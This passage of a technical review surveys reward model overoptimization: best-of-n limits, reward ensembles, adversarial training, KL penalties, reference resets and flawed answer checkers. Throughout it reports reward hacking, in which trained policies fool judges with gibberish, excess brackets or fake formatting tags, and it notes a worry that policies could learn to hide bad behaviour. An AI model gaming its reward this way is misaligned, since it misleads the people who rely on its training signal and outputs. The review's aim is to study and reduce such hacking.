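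They also prove a limit on any selection rule. Let s be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, and C the coverage coefficient of some better policy. If C is at least 16, every rule falls short of that policy by at least s√C/4 in the worst case. With s = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.25. Tuning the rule can't remove this shortfall, so a trainer who wants to reduce it has to improve the reward model.

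### Making the reward more cautious

Ensembles can move the peak in gold reward. Coste and colleagues, whose PPO runs needed only a small KL penalty once they combined five proxies cautiously, also tested best-of-n. With either cautious rule, gold reward didn't fall at any n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The peak either disappeared or moved beyond that point, and it isn't clear from the experiment which happened. Gold reward did fall when they averaged the five scores and a quarter of the labels were wrong. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with single proxies when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

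Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, are less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But on two of the tasks, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of the same 16 more than half the time. A trainer who knows a reward model's test accuracy therefore knows little about how it will behave under optimization or where its peak will be.

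Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs resisted exploitation better than ensembles whose members shared one, as those of Coste and colleagues did. Neither kind eliminated exploitation, because all the members of an ensemble sometimes made the same mistake. Policies wrote summaries that were too short when trained for factual accuracy and too long when trained for summary quality.

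A trainer can also penalize unfamiliar responses without training several reward models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of its error from the proxy reward. They trained it only on GSM8K and tested it there, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard). These are the percentages of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512, which is about 5.2 nats:

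| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty raised the peak on all three tasks and made the later decline smaller. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n, but their table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard the combined score still fell by 7.5 points, so a trainer who uses the penalty still can't choose n freely on unfamiliar tasks.

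The penalty alone beat the combination on two of the three tasks, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing typical responses. In one example, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format, so the penalty may partly be detecting formatting errors. It might work less well against an exploit that looks like a typical response.

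### Training the reward model on attacks

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, also works on reward models to some extent. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores very low. They add about 1,000 of these responses to the comparison data as rejected answers, retrain the reward model from scratch, and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

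The attack worked on large reward models. Human judges compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. One model rewarded responses that just repeated the prompt, another rewarded gibberish in the middle of long text, and the third rewarded text without punctuation. The 70-billion-parameter model is an earlier version of the gold model that Aouad and colleagues used, so their gold model may well have exploitable errors too.

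With the retrained reward models, reinforcement learning could run for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. Peak performance was only slightly higher, but it came later, which gives the trainer more room for error in choosing when to stop. The method also tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Bukharin and colleagues count training steps, so their result doesn't convert directly into nats.

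Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that its reward models share, because the attacker looks for disagreement between two of them. Disagreement also predicts quality poorly among ordinary responses. In a synthetic test, its correlation with gold reward was −0.05 for the reference model's responses and −0.70 for the attacker's. A penalty on disagreement could therefore help against extreme exploits but add noise to ordinary training.

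Bukharin and colleagues say the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long reward hacking takes to appear in training. A trainer who relies on that measure has to let one run continue until reward hacking appears before setting the budget for the next. If the next run uses a different reward model or policy, true reward may peak at a different divergence.

### What a certified radius guarantees

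Researchers who defend classifiers face a similar problem, because a classifier that survives the known attacks may fail against a new one. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that building the best possible attack is generally intractable. Researchers therefore favour certified defences, which guarantee that no attack within a given radius can change the label.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes the best-known method. It adds normally distributed noise to a picture many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation τ and the winning label gets a share a of the votes, that label can't change under any alteration with a Euclidean length below

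$$R = \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(a),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With τ = 0.5 and a = 0.99, R is 1.16. Altering the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. A shift of length R can lower the winning share at most to one half, whatever the classifier looks like inside. The share comes from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

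The defender doesn't need to know the attack, but loses accuracy. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising τ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average certified radius of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the classifier also got more images wrong.

A certified radius is a kind of divergence budget. The noisy copies of two pictures at distance R differ by R²/(2τ²) nats, so the radius of 1.16 corresponds to 2.7 nats. Can a trainer certify a policy in the same way, by sampling the reference model before training?

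Classifiers have an advantage here. The defender can check that a label stays the same just by running the classifier. A trainer has to certify that bad responses stay rare, and people have to recognize the bad ones. As before, suppose reviewers find nothing bad in a million of the reference model's responses, so the rate is probably below three in a million. The KL and ratio caps for rare responses then give these certified budgets:

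| Highest acceptable rate of bad responses | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest K for any policy, in nats | 0.07 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
| Largest n for best-of-n | 3,300 | 33,000 | 167,000 |

These budgets hold for every proxy reward and every optimizer, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. To keep bad responses below 1%, the budget for an arbitrary policy must be less than half the divergence of best-of-2 sampling. Best-of-n can go up to n = 3,300, or about 7.1 nats, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference policy does. The certificate doesn't show where ordinary quality peaks, so a trainer still needs true ratings of the responses that optimization selects to find that point.

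## What happens when the budget is renewed, reset or dropped

An overoptimization curve describes one policy trained against one fixed reward model, with divergence measured from one fixed reference model. Developers often depart from this setup. Some retrain the reward model on new human judgments as the policy changes, some reset the reference model to the current policy, and some train without a divergence penalty.

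### Fresh labels for a moving policy

A reader replied on a forum that FAR.AI's 2023 essay held reward models to too high a standard. The reader argued that a reward model only has to capture people's preferences among the responses that the current policy writes, and only until the next human judgments arrive, so it doesn't have to withstand every attack. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the exploits appear in the responses that people compare, and the next reward model learns to score them low. Each update therefore allows a bit more optimization. The reader also expected a KL penalty to help, and thought that ordinary training tolerates a weak reward model fairly well.

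One of the essayists agreed with much of this, including that the reward model can be wrong about responses the policy never comes near if the policy is the final product. But the essayist thought that current reward models weren't robust enough even close to the policy, and that the number of judgments needed could be enormous. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, a developer might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human feedback. Classifiers had remained very vulnerable even after adversarial training, and the essayist saw no reason why the implicit version in ordinary training would do better.

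The reader answered that the amount of labelling seemed manageable and was falling as models improved. The essayist expected this to change once developers want a model to outperform people. Teaching a new ability takes many more training steps than bringing out one the model already has, and people may not be able to provide judgments fast enough.

They also disagreed about how much a temporary mistake matters. The reader expected exploits of the reward model to appear early and do little harm beyond making the model less useful, which would give developers a commercial reason to fix them. The essayist worried that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it. It would be safer to train the policy, collect judgments of its responses, restore the earlier policy, and train again with the corrected reward model.

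A ratio cap's advantage over a KL cap also matters between rounds of human review. Suppose people review 2,000 of the policy's responses and find no exploits, so the rate is probably below 0.15%. If the next round is best-of-16, exploits can make up at most 2.4% of the new policy's responses before the next review. A KL cap set at best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats would allow up to 39%.

### Four rounds of retraining

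In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested renewal over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and used PPO to optimize a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. The experiment therefore tested fresh labels with almost no limit on divergence.

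Overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large divergences, however the researchers combined the old and new comparisons. The proxy's score distribution still drifted away from the gold model's at high divergence in every round, so new labels only shifted the problem to larger divergences.

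The best results came from training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round, that proxy had four times as much data as the first one, which would have helped even if all the comparisons had come from the original policy. But proxies trained only on the newest comparisons also prevented the collapse, with no more data than in the first round. This supports the reader's argument, because the new labels helped by covering what the policy had begun to write. (The result comes from four runs, while most of the others come from eight.)

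Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Moving the starting weights only part of the way towards the latest policy led to steady improvement but couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimized badly.

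These failures support the essayist's proposal to restore an earlier policy. They happened because long optimization had narrowed the range of responses the policy tried, so the new reward model had less varied responses to score, not because the policy had learned to hide anything. However, a restarted policy must make all of its progress again in every round.

### What a reset does to the count

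When a developer continues training from the latest policy and also makes it the new reference model, the measured divergence returns to zero, although the policy is still as far from the original model as before.

Suppose a developer applies best-of-16, trains a new model to reproduce the selected responses exactly, makes that model the next reference, and does this five times with the same reward model. Choosing the best of 16 responses that were each the best of 16 is equivalent to choosing the best of 256, so after five rounds the policy matches best-of-1,048,576. Its divergence from the original model is 12.9 nats, whereas adding up each round's divergence of 1.84 nats from its own reference gives only 9.2.

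The divergences of the two rounds don't sum to the total divergence from the original model, because KL divergence averages over the current policy's responses. The log ratio between the first round's policy and the original model averages 1.84 nats over the first policy's responses, but 2.71 over the second policy's responses, which score higher. Adding the second round's divergence of 1.84 to 2.71 gives 4.55 nats, the divergence of best-of-256.

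The last row of this table follows an exploit that the reward model scores above everything else and the original model gives once in a million responses:

| Rounds of best-of-16 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent n | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| Nats from the current reference | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Nats by addition | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
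| Nats from the original model | 1.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Probability of the exploit | 0.0016% | 0.026% | 0.41% | 6.3% | 65% |

Resets also make it practical to get this far, since no round needs more than 16 draws per response, whereas ordinary best-of-n would need a million.

If people labeled 2,000 new responses after each round, they would expect to see about eight exploits after the third round, in time to correct the reward model. A developer who moves the reference model without collecting new judgments misses this chance to correct it.

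Resets weaken a penalty in the same way. Ackermann and colleagues note that each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/λ), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/λ). The optimum after k rounds is therefore that of a single run with penalty coefficient λ/k. With λ = 0.1, the effective penalty for always producing a one-in-a-million exploit falls from 1.38 to 0.28 after five rounds. If the proxy overestimates that exploit by 0.5 and gives all other responses zero, the exploit's probability rises from 0.015% after one round to over 99.99% after five.

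### What resets did in experiments

By this reasoning, a reset should be no better than a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found otherwise when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They compared a fixed reference model with one that they replaced by the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. These are the percentages of summaries that a gold model preferred to ones written by people:

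| Model | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

In one comparison, the run with resets used λ = 0.3 and the run without them used λ = 0.06, so both should have the same optimum after five rounds. The two runs reached similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. At equal divergence from the original model, resets also beat every fixed penalty the researchers tried. Gradually lowering λ while keeping the original reference model helped, but less than resets did.

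Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training takes. In each round, after the proxy reward stopped rising, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses as the policy settled in regions where small changes didn't alter the score much. The next round started from there. Longer rounds generally worked better, which fits this account.

The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, where the reward models were trained on fewer comparisons. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times for the middle size, resets beat the fixed reference only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Three repetitions are few, but the pattern makes sense if resets allow more optimization,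 which helps only when the reward model is good.

The experiments also don't show what happens when resets continue indefinitely. A run of 1,500 steps with a reset every 200 has about seven and a half rounds. For the one-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 with resets. These would weaken to roughly 0.03 to 0.05 by the end, still within the 0.03 to 0.08 range of fixed penalties they tried. A hundred rounds would reduce a coefficient of 0.3 to 0.003, well below that range.

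Other developers reset the reference model to keep training from stalling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term may come to dominate the training loss, so that the policy hardly changes. Its recipe periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. It keeps the penalty partly to stop the policy from overfitting to spurious rewards, but if the policy has already learned spurious behaviour, a reset includes that behaviour in the new reference.

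*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a moving reference model with a more selective KL penalty for image generators. A generator rewarded for legible text can learn to produce noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. GARDO applies the penalty only to pictures that the proxy ranks unusually high relative to two other reward models. Penalizing about 10% of the pictures was enough to prevent reward hacking. This doesn't show that resets alone are safe, because the two other reward models supply information that a reset doesn't.

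### Training without a KL penalty

Since 2025 many developers have omitted the penalty in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A program often checks the model's answer against the correct one. The training objective in *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe, has no KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) also omits it, and *DeepTool* (2026) sets its coefficient to zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists five more recipes without the penalty: Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. It also names two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and improved substantially.

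The survey's reasons for removing the penalty concern task performance. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's experiments, the penalty restricted how long the model's responses became, which matters because reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. In Skywork-OR1's experiments, the penalty pulled the policy back almost to the reference model, and scores on a mathematics competition levelled off. *Scaling Up RL* responds that the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models that haven't been fine-tuned on demonstrations. A model that already writes coherent reasoning has more to lose by drifting from the reference model.

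Most of these recipes still limit how far each update can move the policy. DAPO clips the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the latest responses, so an update gains nothing by pushing the ratio past a set range. But each new batch comes from a newer policy, so the limit resets every few steps. If each update raised a token's probability by 20%, 76 updates would raise it a millionfold.

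### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons, using three kinds of reward. On AlpacaFarm, the reward came from a learned reward model. On GSM8K, it came either from a program that checked the answer or from a small language model that acted as a judge. In both GSM8K settings the policy also earned points for following a format. The figures are win rates for AlpacaFarm and percentages of correct answers for GSM8K:

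| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Learned reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 |
| Learned reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

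When the program supplied the reward, dropping the penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the other two rewards, dropping it hurt in every case. The larger model trained with the judge did worst, falling from 37.5% correct to 1.9%, even though the judge was given the right answer. With the judge, unpenalized policies learned to write excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled it.

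The researchers tuned the KL coefficient for AlpacaFarm but not for GSM8K, so a weaker penalty might have closed the gap with the program. They also ran the larger GSM8K models only once in each setting. Even so, if training succeeds without a penalty when a program checks the mathematics, that is poor evidence that a developer can drop the penalty when the reward comes from another model.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

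A checking program can also accept bad answers. *Wrong the Same Way* cites test suites that pass programs written to satisfy only the visible tests, and checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. If every accepted answer earns the same reward, the exact solution of the penalized problem multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the reference model gives correct answers 10% of the time and hacks, meaning bad answers that the checker accepts, 1% of the time. Hacks then make up one in eleven accepted answers, whatever the value of λ, so weakening the penalty can raise them from 1% to at most 9.1% of all answers.

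Real training can depart from this solution, because one set of weights serves every prompt. *Wrong the Same Way* examines the effect in a tiny model that multiplies single digits, trained only to maximize the checker's reward. For each of 64 problems, the checker also accepted one wrong answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalized the same answer. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share averaged 16%, a change within the margin of error.

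The learning rate also mattered. When it was three times higher and the same wrong answer worked on every prompt, the share of hacks rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points overall. Training without a penalty can therefore suppress a hack or spread it. A trick that works on many prompts is more dangerous than one that works on few, but a KL penalty doesn't distinguish between them.

### What developers disclose

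Several developers of open-weight models have published how they use the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model, with the latest policy replacing the reference model every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) states that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo omitted the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. These accounts do not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use a divergence penalty for their strongest models.

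A published coefficient doesn't fully describe the penalty either, because the penalty's effect also depends on how the software computes it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one common method, which places the plain log ratio in the training loss, doesn't on average pull the policy towards the reference model. The gradient of the log ratio averages zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities add up to one, though the method still adds some noise to training.

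Many of these recipes build on GRPO, which estimates the divergence differently. Its estimate is correct on average, but the estimate's gradient resembles that of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. That divergence mainly penalizes a policy for giving low probability to outputs that the reference model often produces.

This greatly reduces the penalty on rare exploits. If the model produces a response in a single choice, and training raises that response's probability from one in a million to 90%, the usual KL divergence is 12.1 nats, or 18.3 if the probability started at one in a billion. The divergence in the opposite direction is 2.3 nats in both cases. A developer who uses GRPO's version therefore loses most of the extra protection against very rare exploits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that makes the gradient match the intended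 penalty on average.
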